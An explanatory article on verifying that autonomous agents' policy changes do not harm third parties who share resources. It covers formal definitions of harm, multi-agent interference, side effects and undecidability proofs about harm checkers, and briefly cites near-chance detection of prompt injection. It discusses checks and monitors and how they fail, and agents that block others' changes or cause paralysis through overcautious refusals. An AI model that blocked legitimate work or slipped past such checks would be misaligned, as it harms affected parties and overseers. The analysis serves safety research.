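# Checking that an autonomous system's policy changes do not harm others in tightly connected systems

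## What it means to check a policy change for harm to others

Software increasingly controls how other software runs. It moves computing jobs between machines, limits how much of a network each user may take, and rewrites its own rules when the old ones perform badly. Such changes often affect people who had no say in them but depend on the same machines, networks or markets. Checking a policy change for harm to others means finding out whether it would leave these people worse off, and stopping it if the harm would be unacceptable. A check may let harmful changes through, or it may be so strict or slow that changes people need never happen. The subject draws on AI safety, database theory and the engineering of large computer systems.

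### The terms

A *policy* is a rule that determines what a system does in each situation. An agent may learn it, an engineer may write it in a configuration file, or an authority may set it. For example, a company's backup program might copy changed files to a storage system once a night. "Copy once a night" is the program's policy, and replacing it with "copy every hour" is a *policy change*. The change is autonomous if no person approves that particular replacement, even if a manager once gave the program general permission to adjust its schedule.

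An *affected party* is anyone whose situation the change can alter, other than the one it is meant to serve. Here that includes the payroll office, which reads its records from the same storage system. A *side effect* is an effect that is not part of the change's purpose, such as heavier traffic to the storage system. It is negative if it leaves an affected party worse off, for example because salaries go out late. The backup program and the payroll office have *overlapping dependencies*, meaning that they rely on the same resource, so one change can affect both, and the effects of several changes can combine there.

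Whether a change leaves someone worse off depends on the *baseline*, the course of events with which the outcome is compared. Formal definitions of harm depend on which baseline is chosen. Suppose payroll finishes at six o'clock after the change and finished at five the day before. If the baseline is the day before, the change delayed payroll by an hour. But if today is the end of the month and payroll would have finished at six anyway, comparing the outcome with what would have happened without the change shows no delay.

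The check also needs an *acceptable level of harm*, since almost any use of a shared resource slows somebody down by a fraction of a second. Nobody minds if a payroll run ends one second late, but a day's delay can leave people unable to pay their rent. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, accept a higher failure rate where the potential harm is minor. They leave that judgement to the organisation that deploys the agents, which is awkward when the harm falls on someone outside it.

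### Two safe changes that do harm together

In a numerical version of the storage example, the link to the storage system can carry 100 units of traffic and currently carries 70. Agent A, which runs the backups, and Agent B, which maintains a search index, each propose a change that would add 20. Each change is checked separately against the current load of 70 and approved because it would raise the load to only 90. When both changes take effect, the load rises to 110, above the link's capacity.

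If a unit is one gigabyte a minute, ten gigabytes of unserved work pile up every minute, and 600 gigabytes are waiting after an hour. Even if both agents then withdraw their changes, the link has 30 units of spare capacity and needs twenty minutes to clear the queue, so payroll, which is stuck in that queue, misses the bank's deadline.

Each check correctly compared 70 + 20 with 100, but the effect on payroll depends on 70 + 20 + 20. More generally, if change *i* adds *aᵢ* units, 70 + *aᵢ* ≤ 100 can be true for every individual change even when 70 + Σ*aᵢ* > 100.

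One repair is to queue the changes and measure the load again before each check. A's change passes, the load rises to 90, and B's change fails. This protects payroll, but B has to wait, and capacity goes to whichever agent comes first, even if the other's change matters more. Another repair is to divide the 30 spare units in advance, 15 to each agent. Nobody has to wait, and no combination of approved changes can overload the link. But both proposals now fail, even in a week when only one agent proposes a change. With thirty agents on the link, each would get only one unit. Real systems also have many links, and the number of possible combinations of changes grows far faster than the number of changes.

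Database researchers have long worked on the same difficulty. Two withdrawals from a bank account can each leave a positive balance on their own but together leave a negative one. Bailis, Fekete and colleagues (2014) describe the standard solution in *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems*, which is to run operations as if one after another. If every operation preserves a rule when it runs alone, the whole sequence preserves it too. This slows the system down. They calculated that servers in Virginia and Oregon that have to agree on each operation can complete about 12 conflicting operations a second, and eight sites around the world about two.

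They also showed that much of this waiting is unnecessary. Operations can safely proceed without coordination exactly when merging valid results reached separately always produces a valid result. In a standard database benchmark, ten of the twelve rules met that condition. On the storage link, changes that only reduce traffic meet it but changes that add traffic do not, so a sensible check would let the reductions through immediately and queue the rest. The analysis only covers rules that someone has written down, so it cannot protect payroll if nobody has recorded that payroll needs the link by five o'clock.

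AI agents run into this problem too. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a case on a live cluster, a group of machines that runs many services. One agent had to find and repair every service running a faulty software version. The other had to prepare a trial copy of one of those services, which would later receive a small share of real users. The first agent listed the services before the trial copy existed, and the second read the software version before the repair. Both reported success, but the trial copy still had the faulty version. If either agent had finished before the other began, the copy would have had the correct version.

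Lyu and colleagues tested agents on ten pairs of tasks designed to conflict, with ten trials each. Without coordination, the agents reached a correct result in 13% of trials. Because the tasks were designed to conflict, this figure does not estimate how often agents collide in ordinary work. The more useful finding here is how much speed the remedies give up. Classical methods were correct much more often but lost nearly all the benefit of working in parallel. Locking, in which an agent reserves whatever it reads or writes until it has finished, ran only 1.04 times as fast as doing the tasks in turn. Making an agent start over whenever its information had changed was slower than taking turns. The team's own method, which notifies an agent of a relevant change and lets it repair the affected part of its plan, ran 1.4 times as fast as taking turns, with correctness about 5% lower.

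Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* why that drawback is so serious for agents built on language models. These agents may reason for seconds or minutes before an action that takes milliseconds, so what they checked at the start may no longer be true when they act.

### Proving, testing and monitoring

There are three ways to gain confidence in a change. *Proving* starts from a description of the system and shows that a stated condition holds in every situation the description allows. One method is to check every possible state. *S-Bus* (2026) did this for a model of just three agents sharing data and covered about 20.8 million states. A proof covers only what is in the description, so if the description leaves out the payroll office, the change could delay salaries even if the proof is correct.

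*Testing* means trying the change in a simulation, on a copy, or on a small part of the live system. It can expose effects that nobody thought to describe, but only in the situations that arise during the trial. For example, if both storage changes are tried on a quiet day, when the link carries 50 units, the load reaches a harmless 90. Reid and colleagues recommend testing the whole assembled group of agents many times, because the same starting point can lead to different outcomes. They concede that the resources required can become prohibitive and that current tests simplify a great deal. According to *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026), the usual benchmarks for agents do not test heavy competing use of shared data, so a good score on them is weak evidence about this kind of harm.

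*Monitoring* means watching the system after the change takes effect and reversing the change if harm appears. It requires less foresight, but it catches harm only after someone has begun to suffer it, and some actions can't be reversed. Lyu and colleagues give the examples of sending external mail and making a payment. Their software delays such actions until every agent ahead in the order has finished, so harmless payments are delayed too.

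The three can work together. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* describes a monitor for conflicts between agents and backs it with machine-checked proofs. The proofs give more reason to trust the monitor's alarms, but an alarm still comes after something has started to go wrong.

### Two kinds of error

A check makes a *false approval* when it approves a change that does unacceptable harm. It makes a *false refusal* when it blocks a change that would not have done unacceptable harm. A *sound check* never makes a false approval, though it may make any number of false refusals.

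Suppose agents propose 1,000 changes, ten of which would do unacceptable harm. A check that approves all of them makes ten false approvals. Refusing all of them avoids false approvals, so a check that does this is sound, but its 990 false refusals make it useless. A claim that a check is sound therefore means little unless we also know how many harmless changes it approves.

*Paralysis* is the state in which a check refuses or delays nearly every change, including harmless and useful ones. Delay counts because a change can come too late to matter, as when a check approves a defence against an attack after the attack is over. A check can cause paralysis without refusing anything. If each check takes an hour, the checks run one at a time, and agents propose thirty changes a day, the backlog grows by six changes a day.

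Refusing a change can also leave people harmed, because the policy already in force may be doing harm. If ordinary growth pushes the storage link from 70 units to 105, payroll is late until somebody changes something. If a check blocks the remedy, payroll stays late, but this doesn't make the check unsound, because soundness concerns only the changes a check approves.

### Where the problem came from

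Weld and Etzioni (1994) gave an early and thorough statement of the problem in *The First Law of Robotics*. They took the title from Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being, and asked how a real program could obey it. In one of their examples, a software agent told to bring disk use below 90% succeeds by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody had backed up.

They judged that requiring the agent to prove every action harmless would take far too much computation, so they let users list simple conditions that the agent must not disturb, such as "every file is either on the backup tape or still on the disk". Before adding an action to its plan, the agent compares each effect of the action with each condition. If they clash, it looks for a way to avoid the conflict, such as archiving the file before deleting it, and refuses the action only if it finds none.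 The agent can therefore approve some actions it would otherwise have refused. On the storage link, for example, agent B might ask for ten units instead of twenty.

Weld and Etzioni acknowledge the trade-off between the two errors in a footnote. Their test is sound, but in some cases it is too cautious and may miss safe plans. They believed that fixing this would take exponential time in the worst case, meaning that the work could multiply with each addition to the problem. They also considered an agent that guards against harm done by others, and warned that it might turn down useful work and spend all its time looking for danger.

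Weld and Etzioni's method, however, assumes that the agent has complete information and is the only cause of change in its world. The second assumption fails for the storage link because agents A and B both affect its load, and each agent's plan was shown to keep that load under 100 if nobody else acts. Weld and Etzioni wrote that how to weaken these assumptions was the most important question they left open.

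*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) established the phrase "negative side effects" in AI safety. In its example, a robot has to move a box across a room and knocks over a vase in its path. A goal that mentions only the box gives no weight to the rest of the room. A designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but cannot list everything else the robot might damage.

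Penalising every departure from the room's initial state gives the robot a reason to resist changes made by other agents. On the storage link, an agent under such a penalty would have a reason to block anyone whose traffic moved the load away from 70. Comparing the outcome with what would happen if the robot did nothing avoids this problem, though "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot holding a heavy box. Amodei and colleagues also pointed out that side effects are only a proxy for what matters, which is harm to the interests of others, so there is no reason to prevent a side effect that everyone likes.

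### Why many agents make it harder

The 1994 and 2016 papers mostly consider one agent in one environment, while recent work considers many agents acting at once. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) object that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, even though the systems will interact in use, where errors that are tolerable in one system can compound. In one of their experiments, two language models had to make way for an emergency vehicle. One had learned the American convention of pulling over to the right, and the other an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The researchers used old models and created the conflict deliberately, but each policy would have passed a test in the country whose convention it followed.

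Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) write in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* that good behaviour by the parts of a system does not guarantee a good effect on the whole, so one has to assess the whole. *Institutional AI* (2026) similarly states that "a collective of safe agents is not a safe collective by default." *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) explains that in finance, when many agents run on the same underlying model, the risks of single firms add up to a risk for the system. Agents that defer to one another more heavily under stress can also move together without any common shock.

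Much of this rests on argument and constructed scenarios. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found few that deliberately connected agents with one another. They also found that agents working for different people in the same organisation may already interact through shared documents, calendars and code. That is enough to create overlapping dependencies without anyone planning them.

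Both dangers are visible in current practice. In an essay for SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva observe that no framework requires or even enables AI companies to test how their agents behave together, so harmful combinations can pass because nobody checks them. Reid and colleagues, by contrast, describe risk assessors who must approve each activity in advance, even though nobody can list all the activities of a general-purpose agent. Many of these systems never get beyond the experimental stage. Others are approved only after their owners narrow what the agent may do, which also rules out some of its uses. Reid and colleagues do not count the stalled systems, some of which might well have done harm, so the number of false refusals is unknown.

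## How harm to another party is defined and measured

Judging whether a refusal was false requires knowing whether the refused change would have done harm. A person who reviews changes to the storage link by hand can rely on an informal sense of what would hurt the payroll office. An autonomous system has no such sense, so it needs a formal definition of harm before it can check anything, as Beckers, Chockler and Halpern argue in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022).

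Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of harm. Ben Bradley, quoted by Beckers et al., called harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and wanted to replace it with better-behaved notions. Two problems troubled him most, and *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) illustrates both with golf clubs. In the first example, Alice steals Bob's clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost them anyway, yet Alice plainly harmed him. In the second, Alice decides not to give Bob any clubs. He is worse off than if she had given him some, but hardly anyone would say that she harmed him.

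A check will approve some harmful policy changes if it ignores damage that something else would have caused anyway, and it will reject nearly every change if it counts every missed benefit as harm.

### Comparison with a default action

Richens and colleagues start from the account that philosophers accept most widely: an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. To turn this into a number they add a *default action*, which is what the agent is supposed to have done otherwise. A causal model then gives the outcome that the default would have produced for the same person in the same circumstances. Each outcome has a *utility*, a number for how well off the person is, and the harm is the drop in utility:

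harm = max(0, *U*(outcome under the default) − *U*(actual outcome))

The zero in the formula stops a gain from counting as negative harm. If the outcome under the default is uncertain, the formula averages over the possible outcomes. Judging an action in advance requires a second average, over the outcomes the action might have.

Benefit is calculated in the same way as harm, but counts gains instead of losses, and the average benefit minus the average harm equals the change in average utility. Two policy changes can therefore raise average utility equally even though one does far more harm. Richens and colleagues suggest subtracting the harm, multiplied by a chosen weight, from the utility. In a model of the drug aripiprazole, a dose slightly below the most effective one cut harm by 90% and reduced the effect by only 2%. If policy changes behave at all like doses, scaling back a proposed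 change will often be better than rejecting it.

A system can make poor decisions if it avoids risk instead of harm. Suppose an AI assistant manages Alice's investment in the stock market and can make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10 to her return. An assistant that penalises all variation in the return never makes this trade. It prefers to shrink or cancel the investment, because it treats losses from the market as if it had caused them. An assistant that penalises only harm makes the trade once the penalty is large enough.

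The definition does not specify the default action. If Alice is Bob's friend, the default is that she keeps her clubs. If she is a shop clerk and Bob has paid for the clubs, the default is that she hands them over, so keeping them harms him. The theft example requires a further choice because the simple formula gives zero harm. Richens and colleagues therefore use a variant that ignores the effect of Alice's theft on Eve and counts the full loss of the clubs as harm. Beckers and colleagues object that an analyst who may choose which effects to ignore can tailor the result.

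### Comparison with a default level of well-being

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern base their definition of harm on *actual causation*, which concerns whether one particular event caused another. Their causal model has variables and equations for how each variable depends on others. For the storage link, one equation adds up the load and another sets payroll to late if the load exceeds 100.

The simplest test for a cause is to remove the event and see whether the outcome changes. Beckers and colleagues also allow the analyst to hold other facts as they actually were during this test. If the analyst removes Alice's theft but holds fixed the fact that Eve did not rob Bob, Bob keeps his clubs, so Alice caused the loss.

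An action harms a person if it meets two conditions. The outcome must be worse than a *default utility*, roughly the well-being the person could reasonably expect. The action, compared with some alternative, must also have caused this outcome instead of a better one. Under this definition, Alice does not harm Bob by not giving him golf clubs, because he had no reason to expect them. The default utility also explains why leaving no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects one.

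For the amount of harm, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, give this formula:

harm = max(0, min(*d*, *u*(*o′*)) − *u*(*o*))

Here *o* is the actual outcome, *o′* is the better outcome in the comparison, *u* gives their utilities and *d* is the default utility. The "min" takes the lower of the default utility and the better outcome's utility. A person therefore suffers no harm by missing a windfall above the default, and an agent does no harm by failing to achieve the impossible. If several comparisons qualify, the harm is the largest result.

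Suppose a restaurant bill is $100, the customary tip is $20, and the waiter's utility is the tip divided by 100, so *d* is 0.2. A diner who has only $5 and leaves $1 causes harm of min(0.2, 0.05) − 0.01 = 0.04. If she leaves all $5, she causes no harm. A diner with $30 who leaves $20 also causes no harm, although he could have given more.

The result also depends on which alternatives the model contains. In another of their examples, a self-driving car will hit a stationary car in eight seconds, and its manufacturer assumes that a driver needs ten seconds to take over. The car steers into a fence and slightly injures the driver, Bob. If the only alternative was to carry on, the manufacturer can argue that Bob would have fared worse. Bob answers that the car could have alerted him and that he would have avoided both collisions. The definition shows that Bob and the manufacturer disagree about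 whether "alert the driver" belongs among the alternatives, but it does not settle the dispute.

### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Both teams work through the same medical example and get different numbers. Half of all patients with a certain disease die without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. The survival rates are equal, but Richens and colleagues say doctors consistently prefer treatment 1.

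The explanation assumes that three independent traits determine whether each patient survives. Half of the patients are robust and would recover untreated, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. The default action is no treatment. Among 100 patients, treatment 1 fails to save the 20 who are resistant and not robust. All of them would have died untreated, so it harms nobody. Treatment 2 kills the 20 who are allergic. Ten of these are robust and would have lived untreated, so it harms 10% of patients.

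Beckers and colleagues compare each treatment with both alternatives at once, and set the default utility at being cured because such good treatments exist. Treatment 2 directly causes the deaths of all 20 allergic patients, including the ten the disease would have killed. Of the 20 patients who die after treatment 1, treatment 2 would have saved 16 (80%). The other four would have died whatever the doctor did, so treatment 1 did not cause their deaths.

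| | Deaths per 100 patients | Harmed, by the definition of Richens and colleagues | Harmed, by the definition of Beckers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 20 | 0 | 16 |
| Treatment 2 | 20 | 10 | 20 |

Beckers and colleagues object that if the default is no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. Similarly, if the default for a policy is "make no change", refusing every change counts as harmless, and a check that only minimises harm will refuse any change that carries risk. Under their own definition, doing nothing can cause harm. In their example, 50 of 100 untreated patients die. Treatment 1 would have saved 30 of those 50, and treatment 2 would have saved 16 of the 20 whom treatment 1 would not. By the reasoning they apply to treatment 1, doing nothing therefore harms 46% of patients.

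Richens and colleagues reply that a default is only a point of comparison, and using one does not mean approving of it. If clinical guidelines require treatment 1, that can be the default, and leaving patients untreated then harms the 30% whom the treatment would have cured. They also object that comparing an action with every alternative counts too many actions as harmful. In another golf-club example, Alice keeps her clubs and Eve robs Bob, which Eve would not have dared to do if he had been holding a club. If the default utility is high enough for Eve's robbery to count as harm, then Alice's keeping her clubs also counts as harm. Under such a check, an agent could be held responsible for any accident it might have prevented.

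Comparing a change with no change is the more natural way to decide whether it leaves somebody worse off, but a check that does this must account separately for the losses caused by refusing changes. The causal definition includes those losses, but it needs a list of alternatives and is harder to compute.

Either way, ordinary trials do not provide enough information to calculate these figures. A trial would show 80% survival with either treatment and 50% without treatment, but not who would have survived under a treatment they did not receive. Richens and colleagues give an upper bound on the share harmed, which is the smaller of the share who die when treated and the share who would survive untreated. That bound is 20% for both treatments. A sound check that allows at most 5% harm and has only the trial data would therefore have to reject treatment 1, even though it harms nobody by their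 definition.

Some statisticians doubt that such figures are always meaningful, because they depend on the assumption that hidden traits determine what would have happened to each patient. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025) traces a long dispute between Philip Dawid and Judea Pearl to this assumption, and offers a way to reason about cases in which outcomes are irreducibly random.

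### From one person to many

A change to a shared resource can affect thousands of people, so a check has to combine their harms. The obvious method is to multiply each person's possible harm by its probability and add up the results. This assumes that one unit of harm to one person equals one unit to another. It also ignores who bears the harm. Beckers and colleagues compare two policies that each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. The totals are equal, but most people would judge the policies differently if one harmed people at random and the other harmed only poor African Americans.

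The proposed remedy is to list in advance the groups that must not bear a disproportionate share of the harm, and to add a penalty if the average harm in a listed group exceeds the overall average by more than a set margin. In the example, the overall average is 0.01, but if all the victims belong to one group of 1,000, that group's average is 1. The list may include every set of five people or fewer, which also protects individuals. But when the penalty is large, any option that avoids it ranks above any option that incurs it. If leaving the policy unchanged avoids the penalty, the check will reject any change that incurs it, however much the change would benefit everyone else.

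Measuring harm by its expected total also ignores how the risk is spread among people. *On Modeling Human Perceptions of Allocation Policies with Uncertain Outcomes* (Heidari, Barocas and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in which one unit of harm must fall on one of 100 people. It could fall on Bob for certain, on Bob or Chloe by coin toss, or on anyone by lottery. The total expected harm is one unit in each case, but singling out Bob seems cruel, and the lottery makes all 100 people worry.

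Heidari and colleagues model these reactions with *probability weighting*, the finding that people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. A function *w* converts each person's real probability of harm, *p*, into a perceived one, and the perceived total is the sum of these. One standard version is *w*(*p*) = exp(−√(−ln *p*)), which turns 1% into about 12% and 50% into about 43%. The perceived total is 1 if Bob is the certain victim, about 0.87 for the coin toss and about 11.7 for the lottery. Heidari and colleagues prove that for this family of functions the coin toss between two people always gives the lowest total.

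They stress that they are describing how people react, not recommending a policy. The distinction matters because a check that minimised perceived harm would shift risk onto a few people and leave the real total unchanged. People also sometimes underweight small risks. Beckers and colleagues point out that drivers treat the chance of a fatal accident as practically zero, but are alarmed by the same chance of death from a poisonous gas. If five million people each face a one-in-a-million risk of death, the expected toll is five deaths. A check that rounded such risks down to zero would record no harm, however many of these changes it approved.

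### Who harmed the payroll office

On the storage link, agents A and B each added 20 units to a load of 70, and payroll missed the bank's deadline. Let payroll's utility be 1 if it is on time and 0 if it is late. Without A's change, the load would have been 90 and payroll would have been on time. With "no change" as the default action, A's change therefore did harm of 1, and so did B's. The causal definition gives the same result if payroll could reasonably expect to be on time, since min(1, 1) − 0 = 1. But if nobody promised payroll any capacity, someone could set the default utility at 0, in which case neither agent did harm.

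Adding the two harms gives 2, although payroll lost only 1. If a third agent also adds 20 units, the harm is undercounted instead. The load is now 130, and withdrawing any one change still leaves it at 110, so payroll would still be late. By the simple counterfactual formula, none of the three agents did any harm. Under the causal definition, no single change caused the delay either. Either definition detects the harm only when the analyst treats two changes as one action, so a check that examines each change separately can miss it.

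Other measures divide up responsibility for an outcome. *Responsibility and Blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, introduced the *degree of responsibility* of a cause, which is 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, explains it with an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, each supporter has responsibility 1. If she wins 11–0, five others must switch before any single vote matters, so each supporter has responsibility 1/6. On the storage link, each agent has responsibility 1 when there are two changes and 1/2 when there are three.

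These numbers add up to 2 with two changes and to 1.5 with three, so they have no fixed total. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) instead divides a fixed total, the probability of the harm minus the lowest probability the agents could have achieved together. On the link this total is 1, because the agents could have avoided the delay altogether. The paper divides it using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint result. The method goes through every possible order of the agents. In each order, it fixes the agents' actual behaviour one at a time, while those not yet fixed do whatever best prevents the harm. An agent's share is the average increase in the probability of harm when its behaviour is fixed. With two changes on the link, the first agent in the order adds nothing, because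 the other could still hold back, and the second adds the full 1. Averaged over the two orders, each agent gets 1/2.

| For each single change | Two changes, load 110 | Three changes, load 130 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm, by the simple formula of Richens and colleagues | 1 | 0 |
| Harm, by the definition of Beckers and colleagues | 1 | 0 |
| Degree of responsibility (Halpern) | 1 | 1/2 |
| Share of responsibility (Mu and Najib) | 1/2 | 1/3 |

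The shares are useful for a settlement after the event, for example if the agents' owners have to compensate the payroll office, but they are a poor test for approving changes. A check that allowed each change a share of up to 0.6 would approve both changes, and payroll would be late.

A check that runs beforehand must also estimate what the other agent will do. If B has a one-in-ten chance of making its change that night, the expected harm of A's change is 0.1, but a check that assumes B won't make its change will put the expected harm at zero. Halpern distinguishes responsibility from *blame*, which averages responsibility over what an agent believed, or should have believed. If one in ten was the reasonable estimate, A's blame is 0.1, even though its responsibility turned out to be 1 and people's salaries were late.

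### What "acceptably low" leaves open

A verifier can prove that the harm from a change stays below a limit, but only after someone has chosen the limit, the default and the method of adding up harm. These are value judgments, and changing any one of them can reverse the verdict even when the facts stay the same. With a limit of 15%, both treatments pass under Richens and colleagues' definition and fail under Beckers and colleagues'. With a limit of 5%, treatment 2 fails under both definitions.

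The choice of default can affect measured harm as much as the choice of limit. Beckers and colleagues describe a patient whose medication keeps him stable at a utility of 0.5, while surgery would restore him to 1 but carries a small risk of death. If the default is full health, medication does more expected harm than surgery. But if the default is the condition he has grown used to, medication does no harm, and surgery does some expected harm however small the risk. Similarly, a check that uses a system's present state as the default will rate a mediocre policy already in force as less harmful than any better one that might fail.

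Richens and colleagues leave the default action to whoever applies their definition, and Beckers and colleagues offer no general recipe for the default utility, since reasonable people can disagree about it. Whether a change counts as harmful can therefore depend on who sets the default. If the owner of the backup program may set it for the payroll office, the owner can get a change approved by declaring that payroll was never entitled to the link by five o'clock. The proof that the change does no harm will be correct under that default.

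## Mathematical proofs about what no general check can do

Even after someone has chosen the default, the limit and the way of adding up harm, no program can always work out correctly whether a proposed change's harm stays below the limit. Some precisely stated questions can't be answered correctly in every case by any program, including whether an arbitrary program will do harm.

### A harm checker would solve the halting problem

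The *halting problem* is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop. In the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved that no general procedure can do this correctly for every program and input. Running the program is not enough, because a program that has run for a year might still stop later.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, used this result to show that a general harm checker is impossible. They call the question of whether a program will harm humans the *harming problem*. Their proof goes as follows:

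1. Suppose a checker called Harm exists. For any program and input, it always finishes and correctly answers whether running the program would harm anyone. It must do this without letting the program act on the world.
2. Take any program T and any input I. T might, for example, try one whole number after another and stop at the first one with some rare property.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that has two steps. It first runs T on I, sealed off from the world. It then runs a routine that certainly does harm, such as deleting the payroll office's records.
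4. HaltHarm reaches its second step only if T stops, so it does harm exactly when T stops.
5. Give HaltHarm to the checker. The answer "harmful" means that T stops, and "harmless" means that T runs forever.

Since T and I could be anything, the checker would solve the halting problem. No procedure can do that, so the checker cannot exist.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) gives a more direct version of the argument. It uses a program that contains a copy of the checker, runs that copy on the program's own code, and then does the opposite of the verdict. The checker is wrong either way, because the program does harm if approved and nothing harmful if rejected.

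Alfonseca and colleagues consider a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than the best human minds. They assume that it can run any program on any input, and that at least one operation available to it harms people. The second assumption is reasonable for almost any system that shares resources with others, but the first is much stronger. An agent that writes new code and installs it on other machines may come close to meeting the first assumption, but an agent that only changes its schedule from "copy once a night" to "copy every hour" does not.

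### Why a better definition of harm does not help

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can correctly answer, for every program, a yes-or-no question about what the program does, unless the answer is the same for all programs. This result, known as *Rice's theorem*, means that the difficulty is not specific to harm. The theorem applies whether "harmful" means deleting records, leaving somebody below a default utility or raising the load on a link above 100, as long as the definition counts some programs as harmful and others as harmless.

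The theorem applies to what programs do, not how they are written, as Gumbau Mezquita (2026) notes in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. Reading a program's text is enough to tell whether it contains the command for sending mail, but no general procedure can determine whether any given program will ever send mail.

This difference makes a useful check possible. If programs on a machine can send mail only through that one command, rejecting every program that contains it prevents all unwanted mail. The check also rejects programs that contain the command but would never run it.

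### Particular programs and proven parts

The 2021 proof concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers want to know about particular ones. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, makes this objection to press reports that took the proof to mean that nobody can make advanced AI safe. It compares the situation to mathematics, where no procedure can settle every statement but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. It notes that a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable, and that writing one that is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. Designers could also build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines, and then the proof's assumption would not hold. The response concedes that real programs can still be too complex to predict in practice.

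Alfonseca and colleagues had already accepted that formal verification works for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but they doubted that a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty could work under such restrictions. The disagreement is therefore about how general a system needs to be, which the theorem does not address. Many policy changes adjust a few settings and are more like train-scheduling programs than a superintelligence.

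Researchers have since made progress on their example of a hard case, recognising busy beavers. A *busy beaver* is a simple machine that writes as many symbols before stopping as any machine with the same number of internal states can. No algorithm can recognise busy beavers of every size. In 2021 there were about 40 machines with five states that nobody had proved to run forever. An online collaboration settled the five-state case in 2024 with a computer-checked proof. Each size has an answer, but the methods needed to find it become more complex without limit as the machines grow.

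Melo and colleagues propose building systems from parts that the designer has proved to have the desired property, combined only in ways proved to preserve it. Every system built this way has the property, and the designer can build infinitely many of them.

Whether individually proven changes are safe together depends largely on whether the proven property still holds when they are combined. On the storage link from the earlier examples, two changes that each do not increase traffic also do not increase it together. But two changes that each keep the load at or below 100 if nobody else acts can together push it above 100, so a library of changes with individual proofs of this kind would not protect payroll from agents A and B.

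Their other proposal works for any model that always finishes. A judge function inspects each output, and if it rejects one, the system sends a fallback output that the judge accepts. This adds running time, and the fallback may be less useful than the rejected output. The method also requires the judge to accept at least one output in every situation. On the storage link, the obvious fallback is to leave the policy unchanged, but if the current policy already makes payroll late, there may be no acceptable output.

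Agents add another difficulty because they call a model repeatedly in a loop. The loop may never finish even if every call does, and the judge has examined only single outputs, not the whole sequence. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the system into a final state after a set number of steps. This makes the system's behaviour checkable in principle, but it also cuts off harmless jobs that need more steps.

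### The cost falls on harmless changes

The proofs show that no check limited to answering "harmless" or "harmful" can always finish and always be right. They do not rule out a check that sometimes answers "don't know", and such a check is sound if the system treats that answer as a refusal.

Such a check must refuse infinitely many harmless programs. If it refused only finitely many, listing those programs as exceptions would produce a check that is always right, which is impossible. Whenever someone proves by other means that a refused program is harmless, they can add it to the exceptions, so every sound check can be improved.

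A check that makes infinitely many false refusals need not cause paralysis, because agents will propose only some of the infinitely many possible programs. In the earlier example of 1,000 proposed changes, ten of them harmful, one sound check might prove 900 harmless and refuse the other 100 because it cannot settle them. Ninety of those refusals would be false. A better check might make no false refusals on the same changes. Undecidability does not determine either figure, so it cannot show by itself that checking leads to paralysis. That depends on how often agents propose changes that the check cannot settle.

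Alfonseca and colleagues expect practical checks to be approximate, with an error rate that may be very small but never zero. A designer who wants fewer refusals than any available sound check produces must accept some false approvals.

This choice already arises with attacks that hide instructions in material an AI agent reads. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites work by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian in which detectors did little better than chance when the attack manipulated the context. They argue that any fixed policy will either admit such attacks or block legitimate requests.

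### Finite systems and the number of combinations

Real computers have finite memory, so a check could in principle try every possibility. A model whose input is *L* bits long has 2ᴸ possible inputs. Melo and colleagues treat 2⁸⁰ possibilities as tractable and 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ as intractable, and a one-megabit memory has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible states.

Combinations of changes to shared systems multiply in the same way. If twenty changes are pending and each may or may not take effect, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. At one minute per test, testing them all would take about two years. With thirty changes, it would take more than 2,000 years. The number of joint actions also grows with the number of agents. If each agent has five options, two agents have 25 joint actions and ten agents have 9,765,625.

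Testing only pairs is much quicker. Twenty changes form 190 pairs, which take just over three hours to test. But pair tests can miss an overload that only three changes together would cause. Suppose three changes each add 12 units to the storage link's load of 70. Any two bring it to 94, which is safe, but all three bring it to 106, which overloads the link.

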